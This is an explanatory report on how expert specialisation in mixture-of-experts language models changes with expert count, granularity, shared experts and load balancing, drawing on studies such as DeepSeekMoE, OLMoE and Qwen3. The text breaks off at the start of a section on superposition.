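# How expert specialisation changes with expert count, granularity and model scale

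## How expert layers work and what changes when experts multiply

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer passes information between positions in the text, then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and take most of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The model can then store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 8 experts per layer, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026).

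Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces expert layers to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues. In that design, a gating network weighted the outputs of several experts, and every expert usually ran on every input. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the few highest-scoring experts, so adding experts no longer added much computation per token. The largest open models of 2026 have hundreds of experts in each layer.

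The model is trained as a whole to predict text, and any division of labour among the experts is a by-product. Despite their name, nothing in the design guarantees that they will divide the work as human specialists do. What kind of division appears, and how it changes as the experts become smaller and more numerous, are empirical questions, and the answers depend on some details of how the layer works.

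### From hidden state to output

A token reaches an expert layer as a hidden state, a vector x of d numbers that encodes the token and what earlier layers have gathered from its context. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, d is 4,096, according to the developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The same word has different vectors in different sentences, so the choice of expert can depend on context as well as on the word.

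A small network called the router scores every expert for this vector. In most open models it is a single linear map, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) notes. The router holds one row of d weights per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, plus a constant in some models:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, call the row an expert's centroid. That is a helpful picture: hidden states that point roughly along a row tend to go to that row's expert. The layer keeps the k highest-scoring experts, runs them, and adds their weighted outputs to the hidden state:

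y = x + Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here FFNᵢ is expert i, a feed-forward network that maps x to a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to d numbers. The weight gᵢ comes from the router's score. Unselected experts do not run, so they contribute nothing.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The softmax function turns the scores into about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, which are positive and sum to one. The layer runs the two highest-scoring experts and adds 0.64 times the first output to 0.23 times the second. Dai and colleagues compute the weights this way, as do Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) in *OLMoE*, their report on a fully open model. Li's general formula applies the softmax only to the selected experts, which would give these two weights of 0.73 and 0.27. DeepSeek-V4 uses another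 function. All of these functions rise with the score, so the choice of function changes how the outputs are mixed but not how the experts are ranked.

Many designs add one or more shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The layer adds their outputs to those of the routed experts. Dai and colleagues introduced shared experts to hold knowledge that all text needs, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. To keep the computation constant, they select one fewer routed expert per token for each shared expert they add. Other developers leave shared experts out, including Muennighoff and colleagues, who tried one first.

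Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI with 896 routed experts per layer, keeps the basic design but adds a compression step, which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes. The router uses the full hidden state of 7,168 numbers to score the experts and picks 16. A separate projection shrinks the hidden state to 3,584 numbers, and all 16 experts work on this shorter vector. The layer sums their outputs, rescales the result and projects it back up to 7,168. Two shared experts process the full-width vector in parallel. By these dimensions, each routed expert has about 33 million parameters. With 896 of them in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold roughly 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's total.

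### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, while the other experts learn little. Dai and colleagues describe this failure, called routing collapse, as one reason to spread tokens evenly. The other is that developers place experts on different processors, and an overloaded expert delays the rest.

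A common remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

L = α Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

The factor fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives, scaled so that 1 means an even share. Pᵢ is the average softmax score of expert i over the same tokens, and α sets the strength of the balancing loss. With 64 experts and 8 active, a perfectly even load makes the sum of fᵢPᵢ over all experts equal 1. If every token went to the same 8 experts and they had nearly all the softmax score, the sum would be close to 8. Training can reduce the sum only by lowering the scores of the busy experts, because the token counts have no gradient.

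A newer method leaves the loss mostly unchanged. The layer adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top k. After each training step, the bias goes up for underused experts and down for overused ones. The bias affects which experts are selected but not their weights gᵢ. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method with bias updates of 0.001, plus a very weak loss term that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text.

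Balancing can work against specialisation. If half the training data were web pages about everyday life, an expert devoted to them would be badly overloaded, and training would divide those pages among several experts. The effect also depends on how much text developers measure the balance over. Strict balance within each document would force a page of Python to use all the experts about equally, whereas balance over a large mixed batch allows some experts to handle mostly Python, provided that others pick up the rest. Li also points out that an even load does not show that the experts have learned usefully different things.

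### Expert count, granularity and sparsity

"More experts" can mean two quite different changes, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as one.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, supply the vocabulary. Let d_ff be the width of the hidden layer in a standard feed-forward network and d_expert the width in one expert. Granularity is the ratio of the two:

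G = d_ff / d_expert

An expert with G = 1 is as large as the network it replaces, and one with G = 4 is a quarter of that size. The expansion rate E is the number of parameters in the whole expert layer, leaving out the router, divided by the number in a standard feed-forward network. The expert count follows:

N = G × E

N can grow because the designer slices the same parameters more finely (larger G) or adds parameters (larger E). The active fraction, k/N, distinguishes these cases. When Krajewski and colleagues raise G, they raise the number of active experts in proportion to keep the computation per token constant. If a layer with full-size experts activates K of them, the finer version activates K × G, and the active fraction is (K × G) / (G × E) = K/E. G cancels out, so slicing experts more finely does not by itself make routing sparser.

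Dai and colleagues give the standard example, a layer with 16 full-size experts, of which each token uses 2. Splitting every expert into four gives 64 experts of a quarter the size, and each token then uses 8. If each original expert had a hidden width of 4,096, the layer has 65,536 hidden units both before the split (16 × 4,096) and after it (64 × 1,024), and each token uses 8,192 of them in both cases (2 × 4,096 and 8 × 1,024). Only the router grows, from 16 rows to 64, but the number of different expert sets a token could use rises from 120 to 4,426,165,368.

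Compare that with another route to 64 experts, in which the designer keeps them at full size and still activates 2:

| Design | N | G | E | k | Active fraction | Possible sets of active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 120 |
| Finer granularity | 64 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12.5% | 4,426,165,368 |
| Sparser routing | 64 | 1 | 64 | 2 | 3.1% | 2,016 |

Both new designs have 64 experts, so a study that records only the expert count can't distinguish them. Sparser routing quadruples the parameters and sends each expert a quarter as many tokens as before. Finer granularity sends each expert the same share of tokens as before, one in eight on average, but gives it a quarter of its former capacity to process them. There is no obvious reason for the two changes to affect specialisation in the same way.

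The four billion figure counts the sets of experts a router could choose, but a trained router may use only a tiny fraction of them. If certain experts nearly always fire together, the effective number of choices is much smaller. A large number of possible combinations therefore allows a fine division of labour but doesn't show that one exists.

### What deployed models use

Expert counts have risen about a hundredfold since Mixtral. For the 2026 models, the DeepSeek-V4 report gives full configurations, and K3's model card lists its expert counts. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms that 16 of the 896 experts are active. Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 4 at the end of October 2026, and the figures in its row come from a description of the model card in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Four older rows come from Li's survey, a secondary source that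 Li wrote with help from an AI coding tool. The survey's parameter totals for Kimi K2 match the rounded figures in the developers' own report, *Kimi K2* (2025). A dash marks a number missing from the survey's model comparison.

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer (N) | Active (k) | Shared | k/N | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% | *Reliability Under Randomness* |
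| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2024 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | – | 3.1% | Li |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% | Li |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | – | 2.1% | Li |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | – | 3.1% | Li |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 256 | 6 | 1 | 2.3% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
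| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% | Kimi |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 128 | 4 | 1 | 3.1% | news.at |

Routing is clearly trending sparser, but the active fraction does not always fall in proportion as expert count rises. DeepSeek-V3 has twice as many experts as gpt-oss-120b but the same active fraction. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many experts as Kimi K2, but its active fraction is only slightly lower because k also doubled.

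Granularity is harder to determine. Krajewski and colleagues describe a hidden layer of four times d as standard. By that convention, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a granularity of 8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 9. These values are rough because current experts often have an extra weight matrix that the older standard network lacked. The same calculation gives about 9 for Kimi K3, but this understates how small its experts are, because their input vector is half the usual length. The measure does not apply to some experimental designs, such as the layers in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) that mix experts of several sizes.

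These models also differ in training data, size, balancing method and much else, so a comparison of any two rows is weak evidence of what expert count alone does. Research designs have much larger pools of experts than any of these models, up to more than a million tiny ones.

### What "specialisation" can mean

Papers that report specialised experts have measured several different things. A model can score high on one and low on another.

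Domain specialisation is the most familiar kind. An expert specialises in a domain if the router picks it more often for text from that subject or source, such as computer code or legal opinions, than for other text. The natural baseline is the active fraction, k/N, because an expert with no preference would process that share of the tokens in every domain. This baseline varies widely between designs, so raw selection rates from models with different expert counts are not comparable. An expert that processes 5% of the tokens in medical text is at nearly three times the baseline in Kimi K3 but a fifth of it in Mixtral.

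Token-level specialisation means that expert selection depends on the token itself, whatever the text is about. Muennighoff and colleagues, who call it vocabulary specialisation, report that OLMoE shows both this and domain specialisation. The two are easy to confuse, because an expert that takes the tokens "def" and "import" will look like a Python expert in any count by domain, even if it has learned nothing about programming. In DeepSeek-V4's first three expert layers, a fixed hash function assigns experts from the token's identity alone, so those experts have complete token-level specialisation without a learned router.

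Functional specialisation concerns what an expert does with the tokens it receives. For example, an expert might raise the probability of a closing bracket when one is due, whether the text is a poem or a program. Routing statistics cannot reveal this, so researchers have to examine what the expert adds to the hidden state, or switch it off and see which predictions get worse. Li argues for such interventions because routing often reflects a mix of word form, syntax, position and language, so a label like "mathematical expert" may not refer to a stable unit.

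Dai and colleagues define specialisation as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". The first condition, low redundancy, is a property of a set of experts. Either condition can hold without the other. Two experts may both focus narrowly on French verbs, which makes one of them redundant, or they may share nothing while each holds a mix of unrelated facts. Dai and colleagues call this mix knowledge hybridity and attribute it to the small expert counts of earlier models. With only 8 or 16 experts, the tokens that reach any one of them are bound to be diverse.

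Monosemanticity is the strictest standard. A neuron or an expert is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Individual neurons in language models are often polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional plane can hold three concepts if each is represented by an arrow at 120 degrees to the other two. When one concept is present, the value along its own arrow is 1 and the value along each of the others is −0.5, which a nonlinear function can cut to zero. When two concepts are present together, the value along each of their arrows is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur at the same time, which is true of most concepts.

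If concepts lie along overlapping directions, researchers need to look for those directions rather than study single neurons. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a finished model's activations. It learns to reconstruct each activation vector by combining as few items as possible from a dictionary that has many more items than the vector has dimensions. Each item, or latent, is a candidate concept, which researchers interpret by reading the texts on which it is active.

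An expert layer is a little like this because it also picks a few items from a large collection. But a latent has a single direction in the activation space, while one expert in DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 2,048 hidden units and can compute many things. It is a lot to expect an expert that large to represent one concept. The expectation becomes more reasonable as experts shrink, which is part of the appeal of very small ones.

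### Three predictions

One view is that specialisation sharpens as experts multiply, because smaller experts, or experts that receive fewer kinds of token, are less likely to combine unrelated knowledge. If this is right, as N grows, experts' preference for particular domains or functions should rise relative to the k/N baseline, different experts' outputs should become less alike, and removing one expert should damage a narrower range of predictions.

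A more cautious prediction is the same improvement at first, then a plateau as extra experts duplicate existing ones or rarely activate. Measures of specialisation would rise as the number of experts grows from 8 to perhaps 64 or 128, then level off. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve in which finer granularity brings smaller and smaller reductions in prediction error. But error alone cannot show whether specialisation has levelled off, because experts may keep specialising after error stops falling, or error may fall without further specialisation.

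The third possibility is that specialisation fragments. The model keeps improving and its experts still differ from one another, but a single expert becomes too small a piece of the model to interpret on its own. No expert would fit the label "chemistry", though a set of thirty that tend to fire together might. Descriptions of single experts would then get worse at predicting when those experts fire, while descriptions of groups would remain accurate.

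These predictions can all hold at once for different measures. For example, experts in the same model might become both more monosemantic and less aligned with school subjects. The predictions are also easy to confuse, because fragmentation and redundancy both predict that removing one expert does less harm as N grows. Part of that effect is arithmetic, since one of 8 active experts supplies a smaller share of the output than one of 2. A fairer test compares removing four quarter-size experts with removing one full-size expert, choosing the four both at random and by how often they are active together. If the experts are redundant, removing four would do little damage unless they are copies of one another. If a function has been split across experts, removing four that are often active together should damage it clearly more than removing four at random.

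## The case that smaller experts and shared experts sharpen specialisation

Many large models now combine small routed experts with one or two shared experts. The argument that this sharpens specialisation comes from Dai and colleagues, who made it in January 2024. Expert models then often had only 8 or 16 large experts per layer and sent each token to one or two of them, a design that Dai and colleagues thought had two faults.

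One obstacle to specialisation is knowledge hybridity, the mix of unrelated knowledge in a single expert, most of which is of little use to any given token. Another is knowledge redundancy, where several experts learn the same thing. Tokens about law and tokens about cooking both need ordinary grammar, so the experts that receive them each have to learn it, and the duplicates take up capacity that could have held more knowledge of law or cooking.

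Dai and colleagues proposed a separate solution to each problem. Splitting the experts should reduce hybridity, because the model can then route a token to several narrow experts instead of one broad one. Shared experts, which are always active, should reduce redundancy by learning the common knowledge once. Dai and colleagues credit the shared expert to a 2022 design by Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced it for engineering reasons.

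The argument explains how experts could become more focused, but it does not show that they will. Experiments are needed to determine whether training uses the extra freedom.

### Tests on a small model

Dai and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of mainly English and Chinese text. Each layer has 1 shared expert and 63 routed experts, each a quarter the size of a standard feed-forward network. Each token uses the shared expert and 7 routed ones. They mainly compare the model with GShard, an older design in which each token uses 2 of 16 full-size experts. The two models have the same total and active parameter counts and the same training data.

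The table gives each model's loss on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Lower loss is better. Sizes are multiples of one standard feed-forward network.

| Model | Experts (shared + routed) | Active (shared + routed) | Total expert size | Active expert size | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2.060 |
| GShard | 0 + 16 | 0 + 2 | 16 | 2 | 1.867 |
| GShard ×1.5 | 0 + 16 | 0 + 2 | 24 | 3 | 1.808 |
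| DeepSeekMoE | 1 + 63 | 1 + 7 | 16 | 2 | 1.808 |
| Dense ×16 | 16 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 16 | 16 | 1.806 |

GShard needs experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. Dense ×16, which runs all of its parameters on every token, has a loss only 0.002 lower than DeepSeekMoE's. Dai and colleagues infer that, at this scale, their design comes close to the best that an expert layer with that many parameters could achieve. They also added the design's two changes to GShard one at a time. Turning one of GShard's experts into a shared one improved most benchmark results, and splitting the experts into halves and then quarters improved overall performance further. With quarter-size experts and 8 experts active in total, models with 1, 2 and 4 shared experts had losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

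A lower loss does not show that the experts specialise, so Dai and colleagues ran four more tests. In one, they blocked some of the highest-scoring routed experts for each token and made the router choose from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with GShard ×1.5 because both start from the same loss. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster as more experts were blocked, and they concluded that its routed experts are harder to replace and therefore less redundant.

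Dai and colleagues also reduced the number of active routed experts without retraining the model. With 4 instead of 7, it still had about the same loss as GShard. A model trained from the start with 1 shared and 3 routed experts active beat GShard while using half as many active expert parameters. They see both results as signs that the experts acquire knowledge more accurately, so a token needs fewer of them.

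Switching off the shared expert and activating one more routed expert in its place raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, even though the amount of computation stayed the same.

### What irreplaceable experts tell us

All of these tests measure how loss changes when an expert is missing, which is indirect evidence of specialisation. None of them measures what an expert does with the tokens it receives.

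Dai and colleagues define specialised knowledge as both non-overlapping and focused. Blocking experts can reveal overlap, since a model should lose little performance if its other experts hold the same knowledge. But it is a weak test of focus. An expert that was the only one to store chess openings, Latin verbs and tax law would be very hard to replace, yet it would be a clear example of knowledge hybridity.

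The comparison with GShard ×1.5 is a better test of overlap than it may look, because blocking one-sixteenth of the routed experts removes similar fractions of each model's choices, 1 of GShard's 2 and about 4 of DeepSeekMoE's 7. DeepSeekMoE also keeps its shared expert, which should limit the damage, and its performance still drops more. But the larger drop could also come from how the router weights experts. In the formulas that Dai and colleagues give, an expert's weight is its raw softmax score, so a low-scoring substitute contributes less to the output. If DeepSeekMoE's router concentrates its scores more heavily on its top experts than GShard's does, blocking those experts would do more damage even if the substitutes encoded the same knowledge.

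Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, ran a similar test on much smaller models, with 80 million active parameters. They switched off one expert at a time in the trained models and recorded the median rise in loss, which was smaller in models with more experts. When they kept the expert count fixed but made experts smaller and activated more of them, they found no clear effect on this rise.

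This result is weak evidence for or against the idea that splitting experts makes them harder to replace, because simple arithmetic predicts the same pattern. An expert is active on about k/N of the tokens and supplies about 1/k of the output on each, so it supplies about 1/N of the layer's output overall, whatever its size. Removing one expert should therefore do less harm as N rises and about the same harm as k changes, even if specialisation stays the same.

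Another result from the same study gives a stronger reason to doubt that irreplaceable experts are usefully specialised. Jha and colleagues trained some models on new text throughout and others on a small body of text repeated many times. In models with 128 experts, removing an expert did 2.3 times as much harm after training with 32 repetitions as after training on new text. In models with 16 experts, it did 1.1 times as much. These comparisons hold the expert count fixed, so the arithmetic above does not explain them. Yet repetition made the models worse, raising the average loss on unseen text from 4.46 to 6.32 in a version with 64 experts. Jha and colleagues think the experts had over-specialised on the repeated text. Experts can become harder to replace because they have memorised different things, which is not the kind of specialisation Dai and colleagues meant.

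### What removing the shared expert tells us

Disabling the shared expert raises DeepSeekMoE's loss from 1.808 to 2.414, which is worse than the 2.060 of the small dense model with a tenth of its parameters. This is probably because DeepSeekMoE learned to rely on the shared expert for every token, rather than because one small expert held more knowledge than the rest of the model could make up for. GShard, which never had a shared expert, has a loss of 1.867.

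The swap also replaces one output with another that has a much smaller weight, although the amount of computation stays the same. In the formulas, the shared expert's output has a weight of 1, while the 63 routed experts' softmax scores add up to at most 1. The substitute has the eighth-highest score, so its weight can't exceed one-eighth. The experiment shows that the trained model depends heavily on its shared expert, but not what that expert stores.

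Dai and colleagues believe the shared expert stores fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) makes a similar claim about Qwen1.5-MoE, an earlier model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It attributes general work, such as parsing syntax and recognising names, to the shared experts, and subject knowledge to the routed ones. In the supporting experiments, with only the shared experts running, the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens for 3% of the questions. With only the top routed expert, the model failed completely. With both, the figure was 82%, and adding more routed experts raised it only to 85%.

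These numbers show that the two kinds of expert depend on each other, as one would expect of parts trained together. They are consistent with a division between general and specific knowledge, but also with many other divisions. For instance, the shared experts might mainly keep the hidden state in a range that later layers can handle. Removing them would then make the predictions much worse even if they stored no facts or grammar.

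A further difficulty is that the test with 1, 2 and 4 shared experts does not show how many generalists a layer needs. Always-on experts whose outputs are added together are equivalent to one wider expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that adding fixed-width shared experts therefore tests the effect of more always-on parameters, not of more separate experts. Dai and colleagues kept the total computation fixed, so their test moved capacity from routed experts to always-on ones.

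Moving from 1 shared and 7 routed experts to 4 of each made almost no difference to the loss. Either the division of labour hardly changed, or it changed without noticeably affecting the loss. Dai and colleagues chose a ratio of one shared expert to three active routed experts for their larger models because it had the lowest loss, by 0.002.

### More combinations from the same parameters

*The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect small experts to be useful. Its example is a model that must answer questions on three topics (maths, biology and business) in three languages (English, French and Korean). If each question goes to only one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for every pairing of topic and language, but if each question goes to two, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages. A question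 about biology in French then goes to the biology expert and the French expert.

The difference grows quickly with more topics and languages. Twenty topics in twenty languages would need 400 experts in the one-expert design and 40 in the two-expert design. The nine-expert model also has to learn biology three times, once in each language, which is the kind of redundancy that troubled Dai and colleagues. Here, routing to two experts removes it without a shared expert, which can help only with knowledge that all tokens need. Combinations of experts can help with knowledge that only some tokens have in common.

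Boix-Adsera and Rigollet prove a general version of this. They use "granularity" to mean the number of active experts, k. For a fixed number of active parameters, a larger k means smaller experts, so their usage and the definition based on expert size move together. Let S(N, k) be the number of ways to choose k experts out of N. Suppose that a second layer has the same number of active parameters but far fewer possible sets of experts:

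S(N′, k′) < c · S(N, k)^0.99

Here c is a small positive constant, and N must be at least a certain multiple of k. Then the first layer can compute some function that no layer of the second kind can approximate well. Whatever parameters a layer of the second kind has, its average squared error stays above a fixed fraction of the function's average squared size.

In the simplest case, every expert ignores its input and outputs a fixed vector. The router then divides the input space into regions, one for each set of experts it can pick, and the layer's output is constant within each region. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet show that drawing the router's rows at random can make at least a ninth of these regions reasonably large. They also draw the experts' vectors at random, so that different sets usually add up to clearly different outputs. A layer with far fewer possible sets can produce far fewer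 outputs, so it must be wrong over much of the space. The proof extends to experts that are linear functions or ordinary two-layer networks.

DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of 256 experts, which gives more than 400 trillion possible combinations. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet suggest that a layer with only one active expert would need around 100 trillion experts to imitate it. They call this a heuristic estimate because they did not work out the value of the constant c.

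The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that training finds such functions or that predicting text requires them. It also assumes that inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution or uniformly from a ball, and it weights all active experts equally, unlike most language models.

The theorem supports small experts as a way to build better models much more directly than as a way to build readable ones. Every expert in the topics-and-languages example has a clear job, but the experts in the proof are random, and none means anything by itself. The layer's power comes entirely from the number of distinct sums, so a layer can gain all the expressive power in the theorem with experts that no one could describe.

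### Inside a trained DeepSeekMoE

*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) directly examined the experts in the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, which Dai and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens. Each of the model's expert layers has 2 shared experts and 64 routed ones, of which 6 are active for each token. If the router spread tokens evenly, each routed expert would process about 9.4% of the tokens in any kind of text.

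Some experts were far above that level on particular material, such as English books, French questions or school mathematics, but most showed little preference for any domain. This supports Dai and colleagues' prediction only modestly, because they predicted that splitting experts would make all of them more focused. Some of the preferences may also be for tokens rather than subjects, since an expert that merely responds to common French word endings would look like a specialist in French.

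Chaudhari and colleagues then asked how much each of the six active experts matters. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which next token that state would predict. The predictions were nearly identical whether they used the outputs of all six experts or only that of the expert with the highest weight. The two hidden states were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 in some layers (1 means they point in the same direction). When the model used only one routed expert per layer, its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose by just 5%.

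The similarity figure is less impressive than it sounds, because both hidden states include the residual stream, which carries what earlier parts of the model have computed. An expert layer may add only a little to it. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before the experts run. The top expert adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it, and the other five experts together add another vector of length 2 at a right angle to both. The top expert then supplies only half of what the layer adds, yet the cosine similarity between the state with one expert and the state with all six is 0.98. The logit lens has the same problem, because much of the prediction may already be present before the experts run.

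The perplexity result doesn't have this weakness, since it measures the model's actual predictions. But a 5% rise in perplexity is not negligible. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the rise corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.05. In the smaller model, DeepSeekMoE's loss was only 0.059 lower than GShard's. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the five lower-ranked experts seem to reduce loss by about as much as the switch from GShard to DeepSeekMoE did.

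If one routed expert does provide most of the routed experts' output for each token, that fits Dai and colleagues' finding that their small model could manage with 4 routed experts instead of 7. It fits the argument from combinations less well. A layer can choose 6 experts out of 64 in about 75 million ways, but if only the top one matters much, the number of meaningfully different choices is closer to 64. Chaudhari and colleagues describe their result as a high degree of specialisation, but it could equally mean that the other active experts contribute little, which would be closer to redundancy. The top expert also varies from token to token, so dominance on individual tokens does not show that an expert has a single role across all of them.

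### Do shared experts help the routed ones?

Researchers need to train models with and without a shared expert to find out how it affects specialisation. Dai and colleagues did not quite do this for small experts, because they added a shared expert to GShard before splitting the experts.

*MobileMoE* (2026), a study of models for phones and similar devices, supplies the missing evidence, but only for loss. It compares two designs with the same total and active parameters. One activates 8 of 64 small experts. The other replaces 4 of the active experts with a single shared expert four times as large, leaving 60 routed experts with 4 active. The design with the shared expert had lower loss for a given amount of training computation.

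*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) provides similar evidence on a tiny scale. It describes small expert layers trained to imitate one ordinary feed-forward layer from Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. A layer with only routed experts failed to reproduce 2.97% of the variation in the original layer's output. Giving half of the neurons to a shared expert reduced this to 2.28%.

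Both comparisons show that some always-on capacity can be worth having, but not that it makes the routed experts more specialised, which was the reason Dai and colleagues gave for it. The most direct evidence on specialisation is less favourable to their claim.

In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models, one with 2 shared experts and one with none. In a pair with 498 million parameters and 66 experts per layer, 8 of them active, they replaced the trained router with random choices, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this did much less harm to the model with shared experts than to the one without. Switching off a shared expert did far more harm than switching off a routed one. The shared experts dominated the layers' output, and it mattered less which routed experts a token reached.

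Li and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the router to learn. If the alternatives produce nearly the same output, training gives the router little signal for choosing between them. When they sampled different sets of experts according to the router's probabilities, the output varied about a tenth as much in the model with shared experts as in the one without. That model's reliance on the trained router also grew more slowly over the first half of training.

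These measurements depend on both how different the routed experts are and how much they contribute to the output. A highly specialised routed expert could still make little difference to an output that the shared experts dominate. The variation that Li and colleagues report is relative to the size of the whole output, so large shared experts reduce it automatically. Their results show that routing matters less when shared experts are present, but not that the routed experts have become more alike.

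Li and colleagues raised the number of active experts from 6 to 10 in four pairs of models with 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Perplexity fell by 0.87 to 2.23 points in the models without shared experts. In those with shared experts, it fell by at most 0.58 points and rose slightly in two of the four. Shared experts helped when 6 experts were active, but the benefit shrank or disappeared as the number rose. Because splitting experts into smaller ones also increases the number that are active, this result weakens the idea that small experts and shared experts work best together.

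The problem may lie in training rather than the design. Li and colleagues' MirrorMoE method fills some of a token's places with very low-scoring experts, which get almost no weight. This leaves the router with fewer combinations that matter early in training, and the restriction gradually disappears. With this method, models with shared experts beat those without them at every number of active experts tested. Their routers also ended up concentrating weight on fewer experts, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of stronger specialisation. The method did little for models without shared experts.

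*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares several finished models and describes a similar shift of work towards the shared experts. It reports that in models with shared experts, these tend to matter most for a task, while models with only routed experts spread the work over many. The paper casts doubt on the idea of single experts as task specialists in either design. This evidence is weaker than that from the matched pairs because the models differ in many other ways.

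### Why Qwen3 left them out

Whether shared experts help is still unsettled, and the Qwen team has built models both with and without them. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) follows Dai and colleagues' reasoning. Its largest expert model has 64 routed experts, 8 of them active, and 8 shared experts for abilities that many tasks need. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 128 routed experts, 8 of them active, and no shared experts.

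The clearest explanation comes from Li, who is outside the team. Li writes in the survey of expert architectures that Qwen3 relies on balancing over the global batch so that common abilities can form among the routed experts on their own. The global batch is all the text that the model processes in one training step, across all processors. Older systems often balanced the load within each processor's small portion of the batch. That portion often comes from one domain, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) points out, so balancing within it works against domain specialisation.

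Even with global balancing, a routed expert cannot process every token as a shared expert does, because that would unbalance the load across the whole batch. Common knowledge therefore presumably has to spread over several routed experts, which may bring back some of the redundancy that Dai and colleagues wanted to remove.

*Demons in the Detail* (2025) provides good evidence that the change in balancing itself affects specialisation. It compares models trained with the two kinds of balancing on code, mathematics and English literature. Experts showed hardly any preference for a domain under local balancing, but clear preferences emerged under global balancing, with many experts processing more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The globally balanced models also performed better. Balancing the load more widely is therefore another way to encourage domain specialisation. But the comparison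 does not test shared experts, so it leaves open whether adding one to Qwen3 would have helped or hurt.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts, 8 of them active. For each latent that is active on a piece of text, it measures how much each of the 8 experts contributes. The contributions come mostly from a few experts. The router's weights do not account for this concentration, because they fall only gently from the highest-ranked expert to the lowest. Measuring contributions to particular features avoids the main weakness of the comparison in *MoE Lens*, which uses the whole hidden state.

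However, these averages are by rank, so the expert that contributes most to a latent may differ from one text to another. Ranking any eight uneven numbers also produces some concentration at the top. The result shows that experts in a model without a shared expert can make quite different contributions to the same token. Testing whether the lack of a shared expert increased those differences would require a model trained the same way but with one.

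After dropping shared experts, the Qwen team soon brought them back in Qwen3-Next, as *SlimQwen* (2026) describes. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 also have shared experts. Qwen3-Next adds a separate gate that multiplies each shared expert's output by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the token. The shared experts still run for every token, but the model can reduce their contribution where the routed experts should have more influence.

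## The case that sparser routing makes experts more single-purpose

Besides making experts smaller, model designers can focus them by lowering the active fraction, so that each expert processes a smaller share of the tokens. Several researchers argue that an expert that sees a narrower range of text has fewer concepts to store, and so less need to store them in superposition. They predict that sparser routing should bring whole experts, and even the neurons inside them, closer to monosemantic, which is a stricter prediction than Dai and colleagues made.

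### Why routing should reduce superposition

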